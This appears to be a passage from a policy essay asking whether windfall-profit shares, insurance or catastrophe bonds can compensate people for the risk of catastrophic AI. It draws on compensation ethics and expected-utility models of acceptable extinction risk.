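Money also makes up for some losses better than for others. *Theories of compensation* (Goodin, 2010) distinguishes replacing what someone lost from giving them something different that is supposed to be just as good. An artificial leg, or a paid reader for someone who has gone blind, helps the person carry on with the same life. A Mediterranean cruise for a bereaved person offers a different pleasure. Goodin argues that only replacement can make an otherwise wrongful policy acceptable, because the other kind of compensation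 forces people to give up aims they had chosen, even if it leaves them equally happy.

Some people refuse any price because money can't replace what they would lose. When a British government commission asked residents how much they would need to leave their homes for a third London airport, 8% said no sum would be enough. They would have been better off in some sense with £5 million, but it wouldn't have bought back their friends and neighbours.

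What money can replace also depends on the outcome. Goodin thinks people accept cash for the loss of ordinary goods mainly because they can buy replacements. A family that loses its house in an accident can use a payment to buy or build a similar one, provided the economy is intact. If a disaster has shut down power grids across several continents, the family may not find builders or materials, and the same payment may replace very little.

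Neither kind of compensation is possible for the person who dies. Payments to a family can replace a dead parent's wages, and perhaps pay for something that makes life easier, but they compensate the family for its own losses. The person who dies can only be paid beforehand. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* describes a hospital visitor, Jones, whom medical researchers accidentally expose to radiation, which gives her a small chance of an incurable cancer. If a court awards damages only once she develops the cancer, no sum is likely to make up for her imminent death. If the court awards damages at once, she can enjoy the money, but the award will be small because the chance is small. It will look as inadequate as Jeb's 50 cents if she then develops the cancer.

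Even the early payment gives Jones something different from what she may lose. By Goodin's standard, then, no payment alone can make it acceptable to cause someone's death. He leaves open whether people may impose a *risk* of such losses, and he allows that a policy may be justified on other grounds. He also thinks we should pay what we can after an irreplaceable loss. We can give £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper, but it would be a mistake to use that figure to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying. A developer would make the same mistake if it treated its windfall share as a reason to spend less on safety.

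Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, explores a stricter rule, under which it would be wrong to impose a risk of a loss that nobody could ever repair, such as the permanent loss of a whole kind of thing, or of damage too great for anyone to realistically repair. Extinction is the clearest example of the first, and a collapse of power grids might be an example of the second. If this rule is right, a profit share can't make a serious risk of either acceptable. But it is hard to decide when a risk is too small to count. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe.

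### Whether payment can stand in for permission

Häggström asks readers to imagine a taxi driver who suggests jumping a bridge that has begun to open, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asks. Häggström complains that AI companies have asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

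A developer can't pay people instead of asking them. Goodin gives the example of somebody who sells your house without telling you, at such an excellent price that you would certainly have agreed. You would still have a complaint, because the decision was yours. Hayenhjelm makes a similar point about borrowing an umbrella from a partner who wouldn't mind. That is fine between people who know each other well, but a developer who guesses at the preferences of billions of strangers is taking the decision away from them. A generous payment might show that a well-informed person in the girl's position would have agreed, but not that the girl herself did.

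Häggström accepts, however, that large projects would be impossible if everyone had to be asked and any one person could refuse. But if people have no veto, it is misleading to speak of their informed consent, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued. Häggström would settle for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw no such elections when he wrote in August 2025. Even if Americans held one, the girl in Azerbaijan couldn't vote in it.

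Payment could still be one of the terms people agree to. Voters might accept a danger on condition that they receive something for it, such as an upfront payment. In that case, the risk is acceptable because they agreed to it.

Permission for one AI release, or a fair payment for it, can't cover all the later ones either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2% chance of extinction would not be reason enough to halt AI development, and calls this figure a "Faust parameter". Häggström, who puts the current risk well above 10%, warns against applying such a figure to one product at a time. If every new model carried a separate 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

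### Four tests for a payment

Whichever debt a scheme is meant to pay, it counts as compensation only if it passes four tests:

- **The right person.** Payment for the risk should go to the people who were in danger, and payment for the harm to those who were injured or who depended on the dead.
- **The right reason.** The scheme should pay because of the danger or the injury, so that if there had been none, there would be nothing to pay.
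- **The right amount.** The sum should match the size of the risk or the injury.
- **A useful outcome.** The money should come in an outcome, and at a time, in which the recipient can use it.

A windfall share can at most be payment for the risk. It doesn't work as payment for the harm because it doesn't single out the injured, its size depends on profits rather than on the harm done, and it pays nothing after a disaster that ruins the developer.

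If payment is owed for the risk, an equal dividend to everyone comes close to paying the right people, since superintelligence would endanger everyone alive at the time. But if the danger comes in 2035 and the profits in 2060, a dividend to everyone living in 2060 would include people under 25, who weren't yet born when the danger came, and leave out people who lived through it and have since died. A scheme could avoid this by registering claims at the time of the danger and letting people leave them to their heirs.

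The test of reason is harder to pass. Because payments under the Windfall Clause depend only on profit, a developer that found a perfectly safe way to build superintelligence would owe as much as one that earned the same profit after taking a 20% chance of killing everyone. If the payment would be the same without any danger, it is hard to see how it can be *for* the danger. Goodin (2010), in *Compensation and redistribution*, notes that compensation normally restores a position people used to have, while redistribution aims to change who has what. An equal dividend that ignores risk is redistribution, and possibly a very good example of it. Equal payments might still be a reasonable way to compensate for a danger of extinction, since it threatens everyone. But to pass the test, the developer would have to owe more when it took a greater risk, and nothing for risk if it took none.

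The right profit share depends on how large the risk is and how much people stand to gain. Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that avoiding harm matters more than providing benefits. If so, a dollar of expected benefit doesn't cancel a dollar of expected harm, and a share that is worth only as much as the expected loss is too small.

The remaining test is whether the money comes when people can use it. Survivors of a successful transition could use a windfall share, but someone who dies in an AI disaster would have needed the money beforehand, and someone who loses a home needs it afterwards. Although better drafting could direct the share to the right people and tie it to the risk, neither victim would be paid as long as payment depends on profits that the disaster prevents.

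## Testing whether a windfall share makes the gamble acceptable to each person

The best case for treating a windfall share as compensation is that people who die in an AI disaster have no use for money, so the share only has to be large enough that the prospect of receiving it if they survive makes the danger worth accepting. A sailor might join a dangerous voyage on similar terms. The shipowner pays wages only if the ship comes home, but sailors who drown couldn't have spent them, so the offer may still be good if the wages are high enough.

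This test is ex ante, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks Jeb's complaint is decisive. But it is the standard most favourable to a windfall share, so a share that fails it is very hard to defend.

### The acceptance condition

Suppose that superintelligence brings someone a chance of dying, and a share of the profits if they live. The gamble is acceptable to that person if

(1 − p) × u(c + W) ≥ u(c)

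where

- p is the probability that AI kills them,
- c is the amount they now consume in a year,
- W is the extra amount they could consume every year if they survive, and
- u is the value to them of living at a given level of consumption.

The left side is the value of the richer life multiplied by the chance of living to enjoy it, and the right side is the value of life as it is. The left side omits p times the value of being dead because the scale sets that value at zero.

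To put numbers on the condition, suppose that life at today's consumption is worth 6 units and that u = 6 + ln(x), where x is the person's consumption if they survive divided by their consumption today. Each doubling of consumption then adds about 0.69 units. For a 10% risk, the richer life must be worth at least 6 ÷ 0.9, or about 6.67 units. So ln(x) must be at least 0.67, which means the person needs x to be at least 1.95, or about 95% more consumption than today.

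Extra money may lose its value faster than that. On a second curve, u = 7 − 1/x, life today is again worth 6 units, but the first doubling of consumption adds half a unit, the next adds a quarter, and no amount of money brings the total to 7. The two curves give these answers:

| Risk of death | Consumption needed if u = 6 + ln(x) | Consumption needed if u = 7 − 1/x |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 6% more than today | About 6% more than today |
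| 5% | 37% more | 46% more |
| 10% | 95% more | 3 times today's |
| 14% | 2.7 times | 43 times |
| 25% | 7.4 times | No amount is enough |
| 50% | About 400 times | No amount is enough |

On the second curve, a payment of any size can only make risks below 1 in 7, or 14.3%, acceptable. Unlimited wealth would raise the value of life from 6 units to just under 7, and a 1-in-7 chance of losing nearly 7 units is an expected loss of about 1 unit, which cancels the gain. A firm that promised everyone on Earth a fortune would therefore not make a 20% risk acceptable to someone with this curve.

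### Where the 6 comes from

The 6 is an assumption, and every figure in the table depends on it. It matches the calibration that Jones (2023) uses in *The A.I. Dilemma* to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster economic growth. Jones starts from a typical American "value of a statistical life" of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

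Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *How to value a life* explains that economists derive figures like the $10 million from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying by a small amount. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. We can learn a fair amount from that evidence about a 1% risk, where the two curves agree, but much less about a 10% risk, where they don't. The ceiling on the second curve also depends on the assumed value of life. It would fall to 7.7% if life were worth 12 times yearly consumption instead of 6, and rise to 25% if life were worth 3 times.

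An older model also produces a ceiling on acceptable risk. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint a thought experiment in which Howard offers people money to swallow a black pill that may kill them painlessly. A 25-year-old man who consumes $20,000 a year would require $243 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. The payment rises in proportion to the risk up to about 1%, then climbs much faster, and becomes infinite at 10.3%, so no sum would persuade him to play Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six chance of death. Howard's formula and measure of caution differ from Jones's, so the closeness of the two ceilings is partly luck, but in both models a large risk requires far more money than scaling up the payment for a small one would suggest.

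The choice between the curves is partly philosophical. The first curve never levels off, so for any risk short of certain death there is some sum that would make it acceptable. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this kind of view reckless. Applied to years of happy life, it ranks a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast lifespan above another hundred years for certain. The second curve avoids that result but has another problem, which they call timidity. Past a certain point, no improvement in the prize makes up for even a slightly lower chance of winning it. Jones finds the reckless result unappealing and notes that much of economics uses curves that level off. The second curve is also safer for designing a compensation scheme, because a share that satisfies it also satisfies the first.

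### How much risk an actual payment would cover

Applying the condition also requires a value for p, on which experts disagree by a factor of ten or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) summarises a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Some more recent personal estimates are higher. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50%, with no time limit stated.

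If we treat the survey answers as chances of death, the median answer would require consumption to rise by 37% to 46%. The mean would require about 3.2 times today's consumption on the first curve and is already past the ceiling on the second. Irving's figure would require 400 times today's consumption on the first curve.

The next table instead shows the highest risk of death that various windfall shares would compensate for, assuming each person's life is worth six times their own yearly consumption. Where the curves give different figures, the first is for the curve without a ceiling.

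| Yearly share per person | Someone who consumes $40,000 a year | Someone who consumes $2,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| $61, from the Windfall Clause's worked example | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| $606, if one firm earned 10% of world output | 0.25% | About 4% |
| $40,000, from Bostrom and colleagues' example | 10% or 8% | 34% or 14% |

For an average American, $61 a year covers a risk of about 1 in 4,000, and the researchers' median estimate is about 200 times as high. Covering even a 1% risk would take about $2,500 a year. Paying that to eight billion people would cost $20 trillion a year, about 41 times what the firm in the worked example owes. A share of $40,000 would compensate for a substantial risk by this test, but it assumes that the world economy has first grown at least fiftyfold.

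People would also count the other gains that success would bring, such as cheaper goods and better medicine, and those gains could make the gamble acceptable. But then the share itself may contribute little to that result. If AI made the average American ten times richer anyway, another $40,000 a year would add only a tenth to their consumption. The share matters most to people who would otherwise gain little from the growth, which may well include the girl in Azerbaijan.

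### Where an extra dollar helps most

Insurance theory explains why money that people receive only if a disaster doesn't happen can compensate them for the risk of dying in it, odd as that seems. Such a payment is useless as insurance against losing money, as in the earlier example of a promise that paid $10,000 only when its holder had *not* lost $10,000.

Insurance moves money between outcomes. A sensible buyer moves it to the outcomes where an extra dollar is most useful, until an extra dollar is equally useful in all of them. *Optimal Insurance and Generalized Deductibles* (Arrow, 1973) extended the theory to cases where the outcome itself changes how useful a dollar is. *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) applied similar reasoning to things that money can't replace, such as family snapshots, good health or the life of a child.

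People who can insure a replaceable thing, such as a house, at a fair price insure it fully, because the payout lets them replace it and be no worse off. Cook and Graham find that people usually buy less than full insurance for something irreplaceable, even at a fair price, because losing it makes them worse off without necessarily making money more useful to them. They may even bet on not losing it, for example by buying an annuity, which pays only while they live, instead of life insurance, which pays only when they die. A windfall share is like the annuity because it pays only if AI succeeds.

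In the extreme case, extinction, money is worth nothing to anyone. Parents buy life insurance because their children would need the money, but extinction would kill the children too, along with everyone who might sell them anything. A fund that saved money for that outcome would waste money that people could have used if they survived. A windfall share is therefore not defective in this respect because it pays nothing after extinction.

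An injury that costs money calls for the opposite arrangement. Suppose a woman consumes $40,000 a year, and there is a 10% chance that an AI disaster will injure her and cut this to $10,000. A scheme can spend an average of $3,600 on her. If it pays only when things go well, she gets $4,000 then and nothing after the disaster. If she could choose how to divide the money and valued every doubling of consumption equally, she would take $600 when things went well and $30,600 after the disaster, leaving her $40,600 to live on either way. About 85% of the scheme's expected spending would then be on payments after the disaster, when a windfall share pays nothing.

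Cook and Graham's theory also limits what the injured woman should get. They conclude that *full* compensation for injury or death is inefficient, because people would not have bought that much insurance for themselves. If a dollar would be exactly as useful to Jeb after losing an arm as before, he would insure his lost earnings and hospital bills but not the arm itself. That might reduce his $500,000, but it doesn't justify paying him nothing.

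The theory shows in which outcomes people would want the money, but not whether anyone could pay it. To make fair prices possible, Cook and Graham assume a large group of insurers whose total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A disaster that ruined the insurers along with everyone else would break that assumption.

### Longer life as part of the payment

Success might also bring longer lives, which could justify much larger risks than money can. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) estimates how large for people alive today. It assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With years of life in place of u, the acceptance condition becomes (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so launching superintelligence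 at once lengthens the average life for any risk below 97%.

Bostrom argues that the gamble should be compared to risky heart surgery, not Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. A patient who will die within months without an operation may reasonably accept a high chance of dying during it.

The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. A table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows that if success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The 97% also assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as a year now. If people discount future years at 3% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a limit of about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years. The calculation also treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40, although Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years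 and dying immediately. Later models in the paper give less weight to extra years in a life that is already long.

Jones reaches a milder version of the same result. In his model, an AI that raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most 4.9% on a levelling curve like the second one above. If the AI also halved the yearly death rate, the limit would rise to 29%. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both change how long people live. Extra years are valuable at every level of consumption, while extra consumption adds little once people are near the top of the curve.

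This suggests that a cash dividend may be the wrong thing to promise. On the second curve, no amount of cash compensates for a 20% risk, but a guaranteed right to life-extending treatment might. A windfall share could pay for treatment for people who would otherwise go without. The extra years of people who could have bought the treatment anyway would not count as a benefit of the share.

### The choice of baseline

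The comparison so far is between a gamble on AI and life as it is today, but life would probably change without advanced AI too. Jones assumes that consumption would keep growing at 2% a year, which leaves less for AI to add. On the second curve, this halves the highest risk worth taking for unlimited wealth, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 14 (7.1%).

Comparing superintelligence now with superintelligence later, after more safety research, makes a bigger difference. A person who could get most of the same benefits with less danger by waiting should count only the extra gain from building it now.

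Bostrom also compares launching immediately with launching after a short delay. Suppose an immediate launch carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and safety research halves the risk every year. Average life expectancy with an immediate launch is 80% of 1,400 years, or 1,120 years, far more than the 40 years expected if superintelligence is never built. But the best delay in Bostrom's table for this case is 2.6 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 3.3%. Even after allowing for people who would die of other causes during the wait, life expectancy is then about 1,270 years, roughly 150 years more than with an immediate launch.

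How long to wait depends on how fast the research goes. If it removes only 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months when the starting risk is 20%, and more than nine years when it is 50%. With no progress, there is no point in waiting. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to Jones's model. A correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error that had hidden cases in which pausing was best.

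The same comparison makes a windfall share look smaller. Suppose a firm could launch now with a 10% risk of killing everyone, or wait until the risk was 2%, and in both cases survivors would have three times today's consumption. On the second curve, tripled consumption is just enough to make the 10% risk acceptable compared with life as it is now, but far from enough compared with waiting. To make launching now as good as waiting, the firm would have to raise survivors' consumption to about 5.6 times today's on the first curve, while no payment would be enough on the second. These figures ignore what people lose during the wait, so they overstate the compensation needed if the wait is long, especially for the old and the sick.

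A developer can answer that waiting isn't an option because a less careful rival would go first. Bostrom takes such worries seriously and lists many ways a pause could backfire. For instance, it might drive the work underground or into less scrupulous hands, or become a permanent ban. If a rival really would launch an equally dangerous system next month, one firm's restraint protects nobody for long. But a firm that makes this argument ought to have evidence for it. If five firms each point to the other four, all of them can go ahead while none accepts responsibility for the extra danger. People outside the race can fairly treat the five firms as a group and use as the baseline the wait that all of them could have agreed to.

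### People with different lives and attitudes to risk

A share that is large enough for the average person can be too small for many others. Jones points out that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble for much higher living standards, and that very cautious people should be much less willing. If survivors' consumption tripled, someone on the first curve would accept a risk of up to 15%, and someone on the second up to 10%. Jones also uses a still more cautious curve, on which the highest acceptable risk is 7.7% however large the payment, so a person with that curve would refuse a 10% risk.

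If each life is worth six times its owner's consumption, compensating for a 1% risk takes about $2,500 a year for an American who consumes $40,000, but only $125 for someone who consumes $2,000. A developer might therefore be tempted to pay each person just enough to accept the risk, which would give the poorest people a twentieth of what the American receives. An equal dividend would avoid this disparity, but it would have to be high enough for well-off people to accept, which makes it extremely expensive.

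Jones's curves shouldn't be applied to the poorest people, because he fits them to average American consumption. On the second curve, fitted this way, anyone who consumes less than a seventh of that average, or about $5,700 a year, has a life worth less than nothing. Nobody should accept that result, so the figures here measure each person's life against their own consumption.

The risk a person could accept also depends on age. Bostrom notes that old and sick people have more reason than others to want superintelligence soon, because they may not live to see it if it comes later. By a simple life-expectancy calculation, if success added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 8 years left could accept a risk of up to 71%, but a child with 70 years left could accept only 22%. A cash dividend that begins decades after the danger reverses the pattern, because the child is far more likely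 to live to collect it.

A developer that settles for a share that satisfies most people, or a typical person, has given up the claim that the gamble is acceptable to *each* person. One defense of this standard is that no public project satisfies everyone. That may be reasonable for a government, but the developer still has to explain what it owes to those who would have refused.

The calculation also can't replace people's own answers. Howard designed his method for people making their own choices, and holds that only the person at risk, or an agent they have chosen, may ethically use it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent, and thinks a developer should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that the model describes what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of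 an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not accept even 1% and would think the question mad.

Häggström may be right about how people would answer, but a quick reaction to a strange question isn't always a good guide to what someone would choose after thinking about it. The same people accept small risks of death whenever they drive. It is harder to answer his other objection, that Bostrom's calculations leave out future generations, whom many people care about. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people was the correct approach, but that it might be part of a better one.

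The acceptance condition has the same gap, because it treats extinction as no worse for someone than their own death. Jones acknowledges that his model treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people feel the chance of extinction is worse. Suppose a mother values the survival of her children and everyone else as much as her own life, so she would lose 12 units from extinction instead of 6. On the first curve, she would need nearly four times today's consumption, instead of about twice, to accept a 10% risk. On the second curve, she would refuse any risk above 7.7%.

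### Promises that may fail

The condition also assumes that survivors actually get the money. They might not, because the firm breaks its promise, or because AI succeeds but competition keeps every firm's profits below the threshold. Write k for the chance that a survivor receives the share. The condition becomes

(1 − p) × [k × u(c + W) + (1 − k) × u(c)] ≥ u(c)

If k is one half, a 10% risk requires 3.8 times today's consumption on the first curve, up from 1.95 times. On the second curve, the ceiling falls from 14.3% to 7.7%, so a 10% risk becomes unacceptable however much the firm promises. Doubling the promised sum doesn't make up for halving the chance of payment. Making the promise more reliable would help more than making it larger, and a binding contract signed before the firm becomes powerful may be more reliable than a pledge. But people facing the danger have to judge k as it stands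 at the time. They have little reason to put it near one when the payment is due decades later from a firm that might by then be stronger than the courts.

### Victims who survive

The sailor's reasoning doesn't work for people who survive a disaster injured or destitute, and leaving them out makes a windfall share worse even by its own ex ante standard.

Suppose AI brings a 5% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a disaster that cuts a person's consumption to a quarter, and an 85% chance of success. If survivors of the disaster get no compensation, the gamble is acceptable only if success raises consumption to at least 1.7 times today's level on the first curve, or 3.4 times on the second. If a separate fund restores survivors' consumption to its old level, these thresholds fall to 1.4 and 1.5 times.

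The fund would also be much cheaper than a larger windfall share. It would have a 10% chance of having to pay out three quarters of a year's consumption for each year, so its average cost per person would be 7.5% of yearly consumption. Without the fund, the larger windfall share needed to replace its cover would cost an extra 21% of yearly consumption on average on the first curve, and 158% on the second. So before knowing the outcome, even people who cared only about their own prospects would want part of the windfall money to go into a fund that pays after a disaster, provided the fund could survive it.

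## Paying the injured after a disaster: insurance, pooled liability and catastrophe bonds

Suppose a project puts a thousand people at risk. It has a 10% chance of failing, and a failure would injure 100 of them and cost each of those people $500. Nobody can tell beforehand which 100. The developer could offer any of three schemes:

| Scheme | Average cost | Each injured person receives | Loss still uncovered |
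|---|---|---|---|
| A windfall share of $10 for everyone if the project succeeds | $9,000 | Nothing | $500 |
| Insurance that pays for each injury | $5,000 | $500 | Nothing |
| An upfront payment of $5 for everyone | $5,000 | $5 | $495 |

The windfall share costs nearly twice as much as the insurance and does nothing for the injured. The upfront payment could do as well as the insurance if people could buy cover with it. Each person has a 1% chance of losing $500, so the fair price of a policy that pays $500 is $5. If nobody sells such a policy, each victim is still $495 short after the $5 payment.

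The $5,000 is only the average cost of the insurance. If the thousand people faced separate risks, about ten would get hurt, and an insurer could pay them out of the $5,000 it had collected. But in this example, either nobody gets hurt or a hundred people do. After a failure, the insurer owes $50,000, so somebody must have the other $45,000 ready. A large AI disaster would probably look like this, because thousands of businesses use the same few models, and one fault could hurt the customers of all of them at once.

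Schemes that pay after a disaster differ mainly in who provides the missing $45,000:

| Instrument | Who pays | What triggers the payment | Where the money is beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance | Insurers | A court judgment or a settlement | In the insurers' reserves |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | A disaster that the bond defines | In safe assets held by a separate company |
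| AI Risk Bond | Investors | A harmful event that the developer defines | In escrow, held by a third party |
| Shared residual liability | Other AI firms | Damages that the responsible firm can't pay | In the other firms' businesses |

### Compulsory liability insurance

Liability insurance pays the damages a firm owes to other people. The firm pays a yearly premium, and if an injured person wins a lawsuit or reaches a settlement, the insurer pays up to the policy's limit.

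A firm may choose to buy too little of this cover. If it could never pay the damages for a large disaster, it is judgment-proof, meaning that damages beyond what it owns do little to deter it. It therefore has little reason to pay premiums for protection that would mostly benefit its victims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that founders of young technology companies tend to be overconfident, and that people who underestimate a risk also underinsure it.

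Trout therefore proposes that the law require the few developers of the most advanced models to carry $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers usually exclude such events, but the law would forbid them to do so here. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that some would sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would fail much beyond $500 million. Developers could then set up a mutual, an insurer they own together, or the government could force insurers to pool their money, as American insurers do for nuclear power stations.

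The most that any company can buy commercially, even by combining several very large policies, is about $20 billion by Trout's estimate.

### What insurers sell today

The actual market is much smaller. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks. Specialist insurers offer other businesses at most $25 million to $50 million each. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own money.

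Ordinary business insurance may soon cover less of the damage AI causes. In April 2026, the news site The Information reported that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions that year. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used. But insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

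These exclusions matter to victims because the business that injures them will often be a customer of an AI developer. Suppose a small clinic's AI system misreads scans and harms patients. The developer's contract typically limits what it owes the clinic to a year's fees. If the clinic's insurance also excludes AI, the clinic may be unable to pay the patients, even if their claims are strong.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about harms such as misread scans and false statements by chatbots. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, as CSIS points out, and most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude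 some kinds of catastrophe. An AI insurance market could work well for everyday accidents but still leave the victims of a disaster with almost nothing.

### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there has been no AI catastrophe. Smaller AI losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

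Insurers have priced some rare disasters quite well without much accident history. According to a 1981 study, the premiums for American nuclear power stations implied that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Researchers who checked the accident record in 1992 found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

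Insurers handled terrorism much worse. Before September 11, 2001, they generally included it in business policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes from such cases that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have recognised but can't measure, and badly with dangers they haven't thought of.

One remedy is to make insurers consider more dangers. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe a yearly exercise in the US terrorism insurance programme, in which the Treasury invents an attack and insurers estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a fuel-laden cargo plane blown up over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and Carpenter and colleagues want a similar one for AI. They accept that AI disasters might be global or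 trigger one another, which would make them much harder to model.

The exercise would estimate how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is, and a fair premium depends on both. If two experts agreed on the damage but put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 50%, the premiums they considered fair would differ fiftyfold.

An insurer that charges too little may go bankrupt when the claims arrive and leave victims unpaid. But if investors have already handed over the full amount, victims get their money even if the investors badly misjudged the danger.

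### Whether insurance prevents disasters

Insurance can also make harm more likely, because a firm that no longer bears the cost of an accident has less reason to avoid one. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counteract it by inspecting the firm, requiring precautions and charging more for dangerous practices. Trout's article is mainly about when insurers do enough of this to make insured firms safer than uninsured ones.

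Insurers seem to be best at reducing the risk of rare, very large accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers. Without insurance, a firm has less reason to protect strangers than customers, because strangers can't respond to harm by taking their business elsewhere. Insurers also watch a few huge policies more closely than thousands of small ones. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes led to more of it, while cover for large spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have made firms more careful.

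Several choices in the design of a scheme make a difference:

- **The insurer.** Mutuals and specialists have the best record. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and adds a surcharge for poor safety.
- **The liability rule.** Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. If victims have to prove carelessness, an insurer may find it cheaper to help its clients win lawsuits than to make them safer.
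- **Captives.** A captive is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. It is unlikely to challenge its parent, and it brings in little outside money.
- **Flat taxes.** The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so careful and careless companies pay at the same rate, as they would under a windfall share.

Trout now works for an insurer that sells AI cover, although the insurer did not fund the research. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are less hopeful, having found that cyber insurers competed on price and did little to improve their clients' security. Trout would probably reply that insurance works badly when limits are modest and many sellers compete, as is the case for most cyber insurance. Still, nobody has tested Trout's recommended arrangement on AI developers.

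Trout also doubts that being judgment-proof is the main problem for the largest companies. On 2025 figures, Alphabet or Microsoft could survive a $20 billion bill, while many start-ups probably could not. Compulsory insurance would therefore be useful for the largest companies mainly because someone outside the company would be looking for dangers. People injured by a start-up, however, might need the insurance money to receive full compensation rather than very little.

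### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI:

1. An AI developer sets up a separate company, which sells the bond to hedge funds and other large investors.
2. The separate company keeps the investors' money in safe assets that it can sell quickly.
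3. Each year the developer pays the investors a *coupon*, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a disaster meets the bond's trigger, the company releases some or all of the money as compensation, and the investors lose it.
5. If no such disaster happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

In the example of the thousand people, the whole $50,000 would be in an account before the project began, and the developer's bankruptcy wouldn't affect it.

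The coupon would also depend on the developer's safety. Independent assessors would score each developer on a Catastrophic Risk Index, and those with worse scores would pay a higher coupon.

AI Frontiers estimates the price by assuming that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want another 8% to 12%, four to six times the expected loss, for taking the risk. The yearly coupon would then be 10% to 14% of the money in the bond. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Regulation and growing confidence might raise that to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, so even the larger fund would have covered no more than 4% of it.

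The cover is also expensive. A coupon of 10% to 14% for an average payout of 2% means that developers pay $5 to $7 for every dollar they expect victims to receive. At that rate, full cover for the thousand people would cost $25,000 to $35,000 instead of $5,000. The windfall share would be much cheaper, but it would still leave each injured person $500 short. At these prices, a designer should probably insure only the losses that would ruin people, such as losing a home or the ability to work.

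Investors want such high returns partly because a serious AI disaster would probably send AI shares down just as they lost their stake in the bond, whereas a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the stock market. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, and AI Frontiers suggests that some would buy the bonds as part of such a strategy. If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers had assumed.

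### Choosing the trigger

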